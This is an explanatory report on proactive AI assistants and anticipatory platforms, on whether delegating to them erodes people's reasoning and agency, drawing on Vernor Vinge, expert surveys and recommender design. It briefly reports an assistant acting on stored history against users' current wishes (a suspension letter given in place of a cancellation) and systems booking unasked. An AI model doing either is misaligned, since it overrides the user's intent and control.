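# Delegating reasoning and agency to platforms that anticipate people's needs

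## What the concern is and the terms it uses

An anticipatory platform is a system that learns from a person's behaviour and offers or does things the person has not asked for. Examples include a video feed that queues the next clip and a keyboard that finishes a sentence. Developers of AI assistants now want to extend this approach to whole tasks. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that starts the next day's work overnight and has things ready before its user asks.

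Critics argue that people who rely on platforms that anticipate their needs will gradually get worse at reasoning, choosing and acting for themselves. The argument draws in part on Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who wrote of intelligence amplification (IA), his term for raising human ability through computers and networks rather than building separate machine minds. Critics worry that IA tools could instead make their users less able.

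### One trip, planned four ways

Suppose a woman would enjoy a long weekend in Lisbon in May. Arranging the trip involves noticing that she has the time and wants to go, reasoning about dates, routes and cost, choosing a plan, and acting on it by paying for it. How much of this she does herself depends on her tools.

| How the trip gets planned | Noticing | Reasoning | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
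| Alone | She does | She does | She does | She does |
| With a search engine | She does | The engine finds and ranks; she compares | She does | She does |
| With a chatbot that answers questions | She does | Mostly the chatbot; she can check its work | She does, usually from what it offers | She does |
| With an assistant that books before she asks | The assistant | The assistant | The assistant; she can cancel | The assistant |

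A person who plans a trip alone uses her agency throughout. Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose among options and act on the choice. She also uses her reasoning capacity, which is the ability to work through a problem and judge an answer without assistance. For instance, she has to work out that if she takes a cheap flight that lands at midnight, she will have to pay for a taxi and will lose half the next morning.

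A traveler who uses a search engine to look for a hotel doesn't have to remember or find the options herself. This is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a packing list, to reduce mental work. The engine's ranking already has some influence on which hotel she chooses, since she is unlikely to compare hotels on the sixth page of results.

With the chatbot, she still has to notice that she wants to go, and say so. She can then read the itinerary critically or just book it. If it allows forty minutes to change planes in Madrid, and she books it despite knowing from experience that this isn't enough, she is over-relying on the chatbot. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better, so booking a good itinerary without much thought doesn't count.

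A booking assistant learns from a traveller's calendar, her past trips and the fares she lingered over, then books a trip without being asked. This is proactive assistance, meaning help that the system starts rather than help the user requests. Researchers define its scope differently. *The New Social Image* (2026) reserves "proactive" for systems that alert or recommend while the user still acts, and calls a system that acts without confirmation autonomous. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) counts any initiative that a system takes without a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. The wider definition suits this report better because, whether the system recommends or acts, it has taken over noticing what the user might need. A single assistant may also behave differently depending on the stakes. *Proactive Computing* (2026) distinguishes notification, recommendation, confirmation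 and automation, so the assistant might tell the traveller that fares have dropped, suggest a hotel, hold a booking until she approves it, or go ahead and pay.

Using the chatbot or the booking assistant involves delegation, which means letting a system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise handle. People can delegate without losing agency. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, builds a theory of always-present assistants around delegation under a "standing, revocable mandate". If the woman told her assistant in January to book any weekend return to Lisbon under £200, the purchase carries out an aim she set, but it doesn't if the assistant guessed at the trip from her browsing. Even with a cancel button, she can revoke the mandate in practice only if she can still plan a trip herself or find someone else who will.

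### Three different losses

Discussions of dependence on AI tend to conflate several effects it could have on a person. One is deskilling, in which her planning skill fades through lack of use. To detect it, a researcher would compare her unassisted performance, meaning how well she plans once the aid is gone, with how well she planned before she had it.

Her teenage son, by contrast, has never compared fares or read a timetable, so he has no skill to lose. Charles Ess, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, calls this "no-skilling" in Anderson and Rainie's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts from Elon University. He means that the settings in which people acquire a skill disappear. Since the son has no earlier score, a researcher would have to compare him with young people who learned to plan without the assistant.

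She might also plan as well as ever but no longer set the aims. Her late-night clicks on beach hotels show her revealed preference, which is what her behaviour suggests she wants. Her endorsed preference, which is what she would choose on reflection, is to spend the weekend with her father. The assistant goes by the clicks and books the beach, and she keeps the booking because the room looks nice and cancelling is a bother. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final choice over whether to use something an AI system produces does not by itself give a person control over what that thing does. After a few such years she may sincerely prefer beaches. That would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. Whether it harms her is harder to say, since friends and guidebooks also change people's tastes, and she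 may be glad of the new one.

Evidence for one of these losses is only weak evidence for the others, and the remedies differ. Practice might restore a faded skill, but it wouldn't help someone whose weekends follow a booking system's guesses. A person can also lose a skill and gain agency. Someone who lets a platform book all her hotels and spends the time she saves learning the piano has probably made a good trade, provided she chose it.

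A traveler who nearly always has an assistant with her still needs some planning skill of her own. She needs it to tell whether the assistant's plan is any good, and whether it suits her or the company that earns the commission. She also needs it during outages, though that is probably not the main reason. This is the reply to a defender of these tools who asks why unassisted performance should matter if the person and the machine together plan better trips, which the IA view counts as a gain in her ability.

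### The argument as a chain

Stated in order, the argument makes six claims:

1. The platform infers what a person needs.
2. It acts before the person asks.
3. People accept what it offers or does.
4. They practise less.
5. Their ability and agency shrink.
6. Taking the tasks back becomes hard.

A story made up of six claims tends to sound more probable than it is. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26%. This figure is only an illustration, because the real claims aren't independent and a person can lose control of her aims without practising any less, but it is still a reason to test the claims one at a time.

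A system would support the claim about inference if its guesses matched what people say, on reflection, that they wanted, and did so better than a crude rule such as "the same trip as last year". If the guesses predict only clicks, the platform has inferred behaviour, not needs. The claim would then fail as stated, but the danger would remain, because a wrong guess that people accept may harm them more than a right one.

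The most informative measure of whether products act before being asked would be the share of a person's completed tasks that the system started. If that share stayed low for years, this part of the concern would not hold. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* points to open-source frameworks such as OpenClaw, which let people run an always-available agent on their own devices. These frameworks are evidence that the means and the intention exist, but not of how much initiative the agents take. Evaluation methods also lag behind. According to *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), researchers often apply standard usability questionnaires to proactive systems, although they have validated those questionnaires only for systems that wait for instructions.

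High acceptance of good offers proves little about the third claim. A better test would be to plant errors in unrequested offers and count how many people catch. People may resist unrequested help more easily than help they asked for. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports on a writing tool that gave both kinds of suggestion, and hypothesizes that users felt freer to reject text when they had spent no effort prompting for it. The study doesn't settle the matter, because both kinds appeared in the same interface and users often could not tell them apart. An unwanted paragraph is also much easier to discard than a flight that has been paid for.

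The claim that people practice reasoning less when they accept a platform's suggestions needs testing, even though it can seem obvious, because it could easily be wrong. The woman might spend the hours she saves planning something harder, such as a week's walk across the Alentejo. Researchers could use diaries or activity logs to find out whether people reason less overall or only reason about other things.

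Claims that people lose ability need the most careful evidence. Almost anyone does worse on the day a familiar tool disappears, so a drop then is weak support. Stronger support would be that, after months of use, people perform worse without the tool than similar people who kept practising, and that the gap remains after a little relearning. If there is no gap, or it closes within days, the claim fails for skill. Agency needs a separate measure, such as whether people's actions drift from the aims they endorse. Most existing experiments test help that people requested or automation that is always on, and neither is quite like the booking assistant. Someone who prompts a chatbot still practises noticing a need and describing it, so experiments on requested help may miss effects on people's ability to notice their needs.

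The final claim is wrong if people who switch the assistant off are planning their own trips again within a few weeks, with little difficulty. For it to be right, leaving must get harder the longer they stay. Lost skill is only part of the difficulty, since her travel history may also be in a format that no other service can read, and the travel agent in town may have closed.

### How widely experts share the worry

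The most systematic survey of expert opinion so far is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds from September to November 2025; 214 people finished all three. Their list of 24 risks included "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, which could leave people feeling disempowered, "cognitively enfeebled" or unable to shape a fulfilling life. It does not distinguish requested help from unrequested help. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, and 127 rated this one. Loss of agency was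 not among the five most severe risks, but the panel gave every risk on the list at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations. Catastrophic harm here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Those percentages reflect what people who work on AI risk believe, and the scale is poorly suited to this risk. It covers deaths, money, rights and privacy but not lost skill or weakened judgement, and five years is a short time for a slow decline to show. The ratings for a related risk, over-reliance and unsafe use, may show the same problem. That risk ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may not capture everything behind those concerns.

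Two earlier canvassings used non-random samples, so their percentages describe only the people who replied. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), a joint project of the Pew Research Center and Elon University, collected 540 responses in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 56% expected that by 2035 AI systems would not let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives, and 44% expected that they would. The pessimists often said that people value convenience and mostly don't use the controls they already have. In Anderson and Rainie's 2025 canvassing, about 250 to 260 people answered each question. On individual agency, 44% expected more negative than positive change by 2035 and 29% expected the reverse. On the capacity and willingness to think deeply, the split was 50% to 21%. The same group was more hopeful about decision-making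 and problem-solving, with 40% expecting mostly positive change and 30% mostly negative. These answers are consistent if respondents expected people to make better decisions with AI and manage less well without it, but the question did not specify whether people would have AI to help them.

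## What Vernor Vinge warned about

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was writing about people who share their mental work with machines long before anyone surveyed experts on the subject. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, he left his job as a mathematics professor at San Diego State University in 2000 to write full-time. Readers know him for novels such as *A Fire Upon the Deep* and for the idea of the technological singularity, the point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. He thought people living before that point could not foresee what would follow.

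Vinge worried about who controls the technology and whether anyone can realistically refuse it. The modern argument that anticipatory platforms weaken people's reasoning depends on both ideas, but Vinge did not make that argument himself. It appears neither in his best-known essay, from 1993, nor in the talks and interviews in which he returned to the subject over the next twenty years, so a critic who makes it is extending his work. He was also enthusiastic about most of the tools in question.

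### Intelligence amplification as a second path

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) at a NASA symposium that March. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed four ways it might come about: computers might become intelligent in their own right, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Most people who imagined superhuman minds thought only of the first, but Vinge wanted researchers to take intelligence amplification just as seriously. He had long been interested in the subject, and he told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that the first story he sold in the United States was about amplified intelligence.

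Vinge defined intelligence amplification (IA) broadly, counting every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on as, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. By that definition, a library catalogue and a keyboard that finishes sentences both qualify. He gave the example of a person with a PhD and a good workstation, who together could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. The modern concern begins with a question Vinge did not ask, which is how the same person would score alone after ten years of using the workstation.

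He also expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be much easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Most of his proposed projects depended on people still having something to contribute that the machine lacked. For example, he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted programs that would combine a machine's graphics with an artist's taste.

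Another of the projects concerned decision support systems, programs that help people such as managers weigh their options. Vinge counted them as a form of IA but thought the field might be "too focussed on systems that are oracular", meaning systems that simply give the user an answer. He wanted something "more symmetrical", in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. An oracular travel planner would give the woman bound for Lisbon an itinerary, while a symmetrical one would let her object that forty minutes is too short to change planes in Madrid and would then rebuild the route. To make that objection, she would need to know something about changing planes.

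This passage is the closest the essay comes to the worry about delegation. In two sentences, Vinge gives a complaint and a remedy but no design. He didn't explain what was wrong with oracles. Since the neighbouring proposals are all about getting better results from a team, he probably meant that one-way systems waste what the user knows, rather than that they dull the user. The systems he had in mind waited for a question, so an anticipatory platform, which acts before the user asks, looks even more oracular. A defender could answer that such a platform constantly takes guidance from every click and cancelled booking, but this guidance is weak, since the user may not know she is giving it.

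### The argument from competition

Vinge's best-known reason for thinking the singularity unavoidable was competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into the machine. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour versions without them.

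Vinge held to this view. In an undated interview, he told Marshall that gradual improvements in computing helped almost everything people do so much that only nuclear war, or something equally ruinous, could stop or slow them. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) quotes him calling human intervention "a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology. Colin Harvey admired Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* but thought it showed a common failing of technophiles, who are unwilling to accept how much most people resist change. His objection was mainly to the pace, since he still expected much of what Vinge described to happen within fifty years.

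Critics of anticipatory platforms can use Vinge's argument about competition, but it is weaker when applied to them. Vinge was writing about bans on superhuman machines, and his competitors were mostly nations and firms. A travel agent whose rivals all use a booking assistant is in a similar position, since she must match their prices or go out of business. A woman planning her own long weekend has no rivals, and is tempted to delegate because it would save her an evening. Competition affects her indirectly, when the airline closes its telephone line because nearly everyone else's assistant books online.

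Competition also rewards results, regardless of how producing them affects workers. Firms have a reason to keep their staff in practice if skilled travel agents plan better trips with an assistant than unskilled ones do, but little reason if the difference is small or takes ten years to show. Vinge's argument therefore explains why the tools spread, but doesn't establish whether people lose skill after adopting them.

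### Who stays in charge

The 1993 essay contains three remarks about power that are easy to quote out of context. The first is that truly productive work was becoming "the domain of a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". Vinge was predicting unemployment, with software taking over drudgery first and higher-level jobs later, and he listed this among the signs that the singularity was near. If he was right, many people would lose the mental exercise their jobs gave them because their employers, rather than they themselves, had delegated the work. This is an inference from the essay, which doesn't discuss mental exercise.

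He later became more hopeful about work. *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment* (Perry, 2013) quotes a talk in which Vinge imagined "bright little sparks" of human intuition and creativity, separated by vast stretches of problems that algorithms could handle. Employers would work out where the sparks were needed and automate the rest. Vinge said he had been "in a tailspin" about unemployment until he prepared the talk and saw how much networks could do with billions of human minds. He also expected a significant number of people to become consumers without being participants. This didn't trouble him because he assumed they would choose it, though a critic would want to know how they came to make that choice.

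Vinge also discussed groupware, software that helps teams work together. He hoped that a program could keep a meeting on its subject and separate members' expertise from their egos. In a parenthesis he restricted the idea to teams, because in politics such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules!" His reasoning was presumably that once a program sets the agenda and determines whose contribution counts, it applies its rules to everyone, every time, and whoever wrote them needn't argue for them again. The parenthesis is missing from the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge was writing about meetings, but his warning also applies well to a feed or a booking assistant, where a company writes the rules for what comes first.

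In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, people become their own superhuman successors and treat those who stay unaltered kindly, perhaps by giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Even in this future, he did not expect unaltered people to have more than the feeling of command. Elsewhere in the essay, he called it a wonderful dream to have a willing slave that could satisfy "your every safe wish (whatever that means)". He doubted that competition would let such a servant stay safe, and the words in brackets suggest he also doubted that anyone could say which wishes were safe to grant.

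Vinge had hoped that discussing IA would lead to clearly safer approaches than building separate machine minds, because people would take part in them. By the end he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give humanity more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge's other reason for doubt was that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, whereas a machine built from scratch might be gentler. Both reasons are about what amplified people might do with their new strength, not about people growing weaker.

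### Keeping people involved

Twelve years later he had recovered some confidence in IA. At the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) argued that it could help researchers keep up as events sped towards the singularity, so that someone could still think and exercise control. Through the internet, huge numbers of people might follow what was happening and offer "safe counsel". He repeated the objection about evolved aggression, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis, and accepted that it was valid. In response, he proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. By July 2010 he was more guarded again. Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that IA might be safe if it came gradually, but he didn't think it would be especially safe if it came abruptly, although many enthusiasts regarded it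 as "a safe and comforting path".

Vinge was counting on amplified people as a safeguard, but people who can no longer tell good advice from bad can't give safe advice themselves. Anyone who accepts his view therefore has a reason to care about people's capacity to reason, though Vinge did not draw that conclusion.

Vinge did discuss dependence on equipment. Speaking to programmers at the USENIX conference, he described a "treacherous psychological blindspot" that leads people to happily ignore a habit's catastrophic risk when nobody can quantify it and the habit's rewards keep growing (Vinge, 2005). His example was the spread of microchips into almost every manufactured thing, which made chips a single point of failure. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because he thought they might save civilization in a collapse, though not a large number of lives.

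In notes for another talk, Vinge (2010) expressed the same worry, writing that "Software stabilized systems replace intrinsically stable systems." A tricycle stays upright because of its shape, whereas a self-balancing scooter stays upright only while its program runs. He expected physical reality to become as volatile as financial markets as more of the world came to depend on software in this way. In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (Farrell, 2006), he says that if a car's computer dies, the car won't move even with a 450-horsepower engine, and the owner can do little about it.

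Vinge applied the line to machines and infrastructure. If it were extended to people, it would mean that a traveller who can plan her own trip is stable in herself, while one who can't depends on the software. His hobbyists are relevant to human skill, but they suggest a different remedy from the one critics of anticipatory platforms usually want. A society preparing for a collapse needs only a few people who remember the old ways, but their knowledge doesn't help a traveller judge what her own assistant has booked for her.

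Vinge (2011) told librarians that humans have always found ways to "outsource cognitive function", such as writing, which outsources memory, and money, which makes it possible to compare very different objects. He thought search would improve if it used more information about the user, including where she was looking and what she was saying. Eventually, he thought, people might often get solutions as fast as they could imagine problems. He presented this as a goal, although he found it "unsettling" that the librarian's craft might become a seamless part of thinking.

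In the same talk, Vinge paraphrased the science fiction writer David Brin on how people and computers might divide the labour. Computers would supply processing power, and people would supply what they have always been good at, "desire, setting goals and aims". A search engine that waits for a query leaves that role to people, but an assistant that infers from a woman's browsing that she wants a beach holiday, and then books one, takes over part of it. On Brin's account, she would have little left to contribute. Vinge saw no such conflict, perhaps because he imagined the extra information being used to answer her questions better.

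Around 2012, Vinge imagined personal aides that would bring statistical analysis into everyday choices. He asked whether people would put up with them and, like the critics, whether they would suppress human intelligence. On the whole he thought they would do the opposite and help make the public a more powerful intellectual force than ever. But he also warned that losing the automation would be a disaster, that the companies or governments running it could abuse it, and that people might outsource their moral responsibility along with their calculations. The first warning assumes that people would no longer manage easily without the aides, which is the closest he came to saying that their own abilities would decline.

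### *Rainbows End*

Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in San Diego in 2025, and he dedicated it to Wikipedia, Google, eBay and other "Internet-based cognitive tools". Its hero, Robert Gu, is a celebrated poet who has recovered from Alzheimer's disease through new treatments. James Pulizzi recounts in the Los Angeles Review of Books that Gu goes back to school with other rejuvenated old people to learn how to live in an economy where knowledge is easy to get. Everyone wears computers in their clothes and contact lenses and can query a database at any time, so the valuable skill is working with people who know other things. Stewart Brand notes in his review, *Vinge's Singular Vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), that schools teach "Search and Analysis" to young and old alike as the core skill.

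Most of this is help that people request, and in Vinge's future they replace old skills with new ones. But the novel has a darker side. In a passage that Pulizzi quotes, a student called Juan listens to a classmate explain a machine, but when her explanation turns mathematical, he "just saved it". This looks very much like cognitive offloading in place of understanding, though it is one line in a long book. Brand mentions "just-in-time training", which lets people absorb a new language or another skill quickly but is so immersive that they may get permanently stuck in it. The training itself causes that damage, so the example is a poor parallel for a skill that fades through lack of use.

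Pulizzi argues that Vinge feared the tools would take away liberty while seeming to increase it, not that people would give up reasoning. He attributes the latter fear to the writer Nicholas Carr, and to Plato, who worried that writing would make people forgetful. The novel's plot supports this reading. The government can take control of any processor, and one intelligence officer is secretly developing a way to control what people believe. Vinge told the interviewer for Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* that nations have an interest in giving creative people an "illusion of freedom", because the economy depends on them. He hoped the illusion would have to become more like real freedom than any society had yet achieved.

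### Two stories about helpful machines

In *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, McCauley (2009) asked Vinge which tools he used to boost his own thinking. Vinge replied that the world was "almost to the point of" Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", and that he searched online from minute to minute. In Leinster's story, published in 1946, homes have networked terminals called logics. A manufacturing fault gives one of them, Joe, a drive to be useful, and soon every logic will answer any question, including how to get away with murder. The authorities can't shut the network down because people have forgotten how to run a civilization without it.

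Joe expands the service without being asked, but after that the logics mostly answer requests. Leinster's joke about a forgotten civilization is a brief version of the modern worry. Vinge instead praised the story to Marshall for describing important features of the internet and search engines, and admitted that he hadn't understood it when he first came across it.

Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko" (1998) describes a true anticipatory platform. According to the plot summary in Writing Atlas' *Maneki Neko*, Tsuyoshi carries a device that tells him to do small favours for strangers. It has him buy a second coffee and take it to a dejected businessman in the street. It once prompted him to start a conversation with the woman he later married. One day his wife, prompted by her own device, asks him to deliver a maneki neko, a beckoning cat figure, to a hotel. There, his device has him buy a bottle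 of aftershave and give it to a man in the lobby. He finds that his errands are part of a campaign of harassment against a woman who has caught a software pirate. Her bodyguard, who is allergic to the aftershave, ties him up.

Tsuyoshi reasons well throughout but has no idea what his actions jointly accomplish, so the story illustrates a loss of agency without deskilling. He doesn't see this as a loss. When the woman accuses him of freeloading, he defends the exchange of gifts as part of his culture and suggests that his people may be happier than hers. Vinge cited the story in several talks, usually as an example of what networks of people can do, and called it an "early, insightful, and funny illustration" of their power. Readers who find the story sinister are responding to Sterling's writing, since Vinge did little to encourage that reading.

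### Vinge as an advocate

A defender of anticipatory tools could fairly claim Vinge as an ally. He told Marshall that he found IA very attractive, and that it attracts many people "because we ourselves can remain active players". In the talk that Perry quotes, he said he was very much in favour of it. He told Reason that he hoped Google, eBay and Wikipedia were early signs of "much more spectacular developments". When the interviewer confessed to feeling hobbled without an internet connection, Vinge answered "Me too!" and didn't elaborate. A critic of dependence would see that exchange as a symptom. Vinge seems to have found the dependence acceptable, which is reasonable for someone who judges the person and the machine as a team.

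The political scientist Henry Farrell, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, traces both sides of Silicon Valley's main argument about AI to Vinge's 1993 essay. One side expects uncontrollable machines to crush humanity, and the other expects AI-augmented people to spread through the cosmos. Farrell calls this choice "Vinge's Fork" and thinks both sides are misleading. He prefers to compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which people have never fully understood but have learned to live with by setting one against another. Neither side of the fork describes people slowly losing the ability to plan a weekend. Those who worry about that loss share Vinge's interest in human-machine teams, but they need their own evidence of how such teams affect the human.

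## How a platform learns a person and decides to act unasked

A booking assistant might reserve a hotel in Lisbon before its user has mentioned the city. To do this, it records what she does, condenses the records into a model of her, uses the model to predict what she will want next, and checks the prediction against some standard to decide whether to stay silent, make a suggestion or act. It then records her reaction too. Feeds and keyboards repeat these steps many times a minute, though their mistakes are usually less serious.

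### The records

A person tells a platform some things deliberately, such as her home airport or a star rating. The platform learns much more from how she uses it, including what she opened, how long she stayed, what she scrolled past, and what she bought and at what hour. Engineers like this usage data because there is so much of it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explains that they trained YouTube's recommender on which videos people finished because viewing produced vastly more data than the site's thumbs-up buttons and surveys.

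The personal assistants that appeared in the autumn of 2026 also read what people write. Meta's assistant, Muse, learns from conversations and works in email and other apps that its user connects, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Social Media Today reports that it also draws on her Facebook and Instagram profiles. Messages can state a plan outright, as when she emails her father that she'll visit in May, while an hour spent looking at beach hotels could mean many things. An assistant with access to both is more likely than a feed to work out what she would want on reflection, provided its designers give the email more weight.

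The source of a guess also affects whether she can understand it. *The New Social Image*, in its review of earlier research, distinguishes explicit anticipation, based on preferences a person has stated, from implicit anticipation, based on data the system gathers automatically. People can usually see why a system acted on something they told it, but have more trouble when it acted on a pattern in their behaviour that they may not know about.

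### The model of the person

The simplest way to model someone is to compare her with other people. If most customers who stayed in the same three hotels went to Porto next, a travel site offers her Porto. Nobody has to know why they went. The method works poorly for new customers, who have no record to match, and for anyone with unusual tastes.

Many large recommenders instead learn a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each person and each item, and adjust the numbers until people's vectors fit those of the items they chose. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and hers is (0.9, 0.2). A beach hotel has (0.8, 0.1) and a hotel near the museums has (0.1, 0.9). The recommender multiplies her list by each hotel's, number by number, and adds the results. The beach hotel gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the museum hotel gets 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the beach hotel is ranked first. Real lists can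 have hundreds of numbers, most of which don't match anything a person could name, such as "likes beaches", and she can't open her own list and correct it.

An AI assistant can keep a model of its user that the user can read, because the model is written in sentences. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT came to keep one. From April 2024, ChatGPT stored notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through many past chats and writes up what seems relevant. In 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory around this process. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a work trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT plans around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, which it learned about in earlier conversations. After the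 trip, it updates its note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went. ChatGPT remembered these details without being asked, but it made the plan at the user's request.

Users can open a summary of the memory, correct it and dismiss details, though erasing something takes more work. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory to delete it and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove the information from the summary, files, connected apps and any other chats where it appears.

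Relying on stored history can also lead an assistant to act against what a person wants now. *When History Overrides Intent* tested assistants that answer requests, not ones that anticipate them. In its last experiment, with 360 participants, some users wanted to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant relied on earlier exchanges and gave them a letter that only suspended it. Three-quarters of these users sent the letter. Most of the senders may have come to accept suspending, but 11 reported that they still meant to cancel. An assistant that acts before anyone asks has no current instruction to follow, so it depends even more on its stored picture of the user.

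### What people click and what they want

The model scores each thing the platform could offer by estimating whatever the engineers chose to measure. Covington and his colleagues ranked videos by how long people would probably watch them. Ranking by clicks had favoured videos with misleading titles, which people opened and then abandoned. Viewing time was a better target, but it is still a revealed preference, meaning that it measures what people do.

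*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, works out how far such measures can mislead. It models a user as two decision-makers in one person. The impulsive one carries on whenever the next item is tempting. The reflective one compares the value of the next stretch of the feed with that of whatever else the user could be doing, but gets to decide only when the impulsive one isn't tempted. The time a user spends therefore depends on both how valuable and how tempting the content is, and the platform observes only the time.

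An invented example shows how large the gap can get. Suppose each clip lasts a minute, and a minute of her evening is worth 1 to her. A feed of travel guides contains four clips that are worth 3 each to her on reflection, after which the guides repeat themselves and are worth nothing. The guides have no pull, so she stops after four, for a net gain of 4 × (3 − 1) = 8.

The first four clips in a feed of hotel-pool clips are worth 2 each to her, and the rest are worth nothing. After each clip, she has a 90% chance of watching another on impulse. Once she has seen the four good ones, she watches an average of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 more. She gains 4 × (2 − 1) = 4 from the good clips and loses 9 over the nine wasted minutes, which leaves her at −5. The platform records an average of 13 minutes for the pool clips and four for the guides. If its engineers treat viewing time as a measure of what she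 wants, they will conclude that she likes the pool clips about three times as much as the guides.

The platform can't detect this mistake from average viewing time. Thirteen pool clips that were each worth 2 to her, with no pull, would also fill 13 minutes, and she would end the evening 13 better off. The platform needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart. In the example she doesn't foresee the binge, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a person's reflective side does look ahead and may decide to leave the app closed. Someone who deletes an app, or sets herself a time limit in the afternoon, gives the platform evidence that her viewing time doesn't. The platform could also ask her. Her tastes stay the same throughout the example, so the platform misreads what she wants without changing it. A later section takes up whether prediction also changes what people want.

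What people say on reflection is not always the truth about them. People put worthy documentaries on their lists and never watch them, and a woman who tells her assistant that she wants to visit museums may find them dull. In the model, only the welfare of a person's reflective side counts. Anyone who rejects that assumption will worry less about the pool clips, though few people would defend the ninth extra clip.

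The model also suits feeds better than bookings, since people rarely buy a flight on the kind of impulse that leads them to watch one more clip. But an assistant that acts on browsing repeats the feed's mistake at greater expense. It might reserve a hotel room because someone spent thirteen minutes browsing idly on a Tuesday night.

### When to act on a guess

An assistant that has made a good guess about what someone wants must still choose whether to act, ask, keep monitoring, wait or deliberately refrain. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. The best-known answer is in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can make the next move. Horvitz's example, LookOut, was already a full anticipatory system. It examined an email as its user read it and estimated the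 probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and drafted the appointment.

A simplified version of his rule needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the person wants the help, B the benefit to her if she does, and C the cost to her if she doesn't. Acting brings her pB − (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing brings zero, so the system should act when

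p > C/(B + C).

Suppose a draft appointment saves her three units of trouble when she wants it and takes one unit of trouble to close when she doesn't. With B = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/4, so the program should go ahead whenever p exceeds that, even if it is probably wrong. This helps explain why the makers of keyboards and feeds can tolerate so many wrong guesses, since each one is little trouble to the user. For a non-refundable flight, if a wanted booking is still worth 3 but an unwanted one costs 27, p has to exceed 0.9.

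Suggesting usually does less good than acting when the guess is right and less damage when it is wrong. Suppose suggesting the flight is worth 2 if she wants it and −0.5 if she doesn't. Suggesting is then better than silence once p, the probability that she wants it, passes 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Booking is better than suggesting only when 3p − 27(1 − p) exceeds 2p − 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.96. The assistant should therefore stay silent below 20%, suggest the flight between 20% and 96%, and book it only above 96%.

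Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they leave to the person. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which became the model for many others. At the low levels, the computer does nothing or lists some options. In the middle, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it does so unless she objects within a set time. Near the top, it acts and informs her afterwards, or informs her only if the program determines that it should. The difference between requiring approval and allowing objection matters when a person is too busy to respond, because a platform that suggests a flight will then buy it unless it needs her approval.

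People don't always like the higher levels. *The New Social Image* summarises an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2019) in which people preferred a service robot that guessed what they needed and let them confirm it. They thought a robot that went straight to proposing or taking actions intruded on their decision.

The result of Horvitz's rule depends on numbers the company chooses. A travel site that earns a commission could count its own revenue in B and count the customer's lost evening as almost nothing in C. The rule in its simple form also treats each offer separately, although interruptions compete with one another. Ferreira imagines an assistant with three things to report at once: an urgent warning from its user's workplace, several messages from relatives about a child's school, and a reminder to get up after hours without moving. Each might pass the threshold by itself. A good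 assistant would raise the warning immediately, hold the reminder for a pause and summarise the messages later. It would have to put the messages first if they reported that a child was on the way to hospital.

### A price for lost practice

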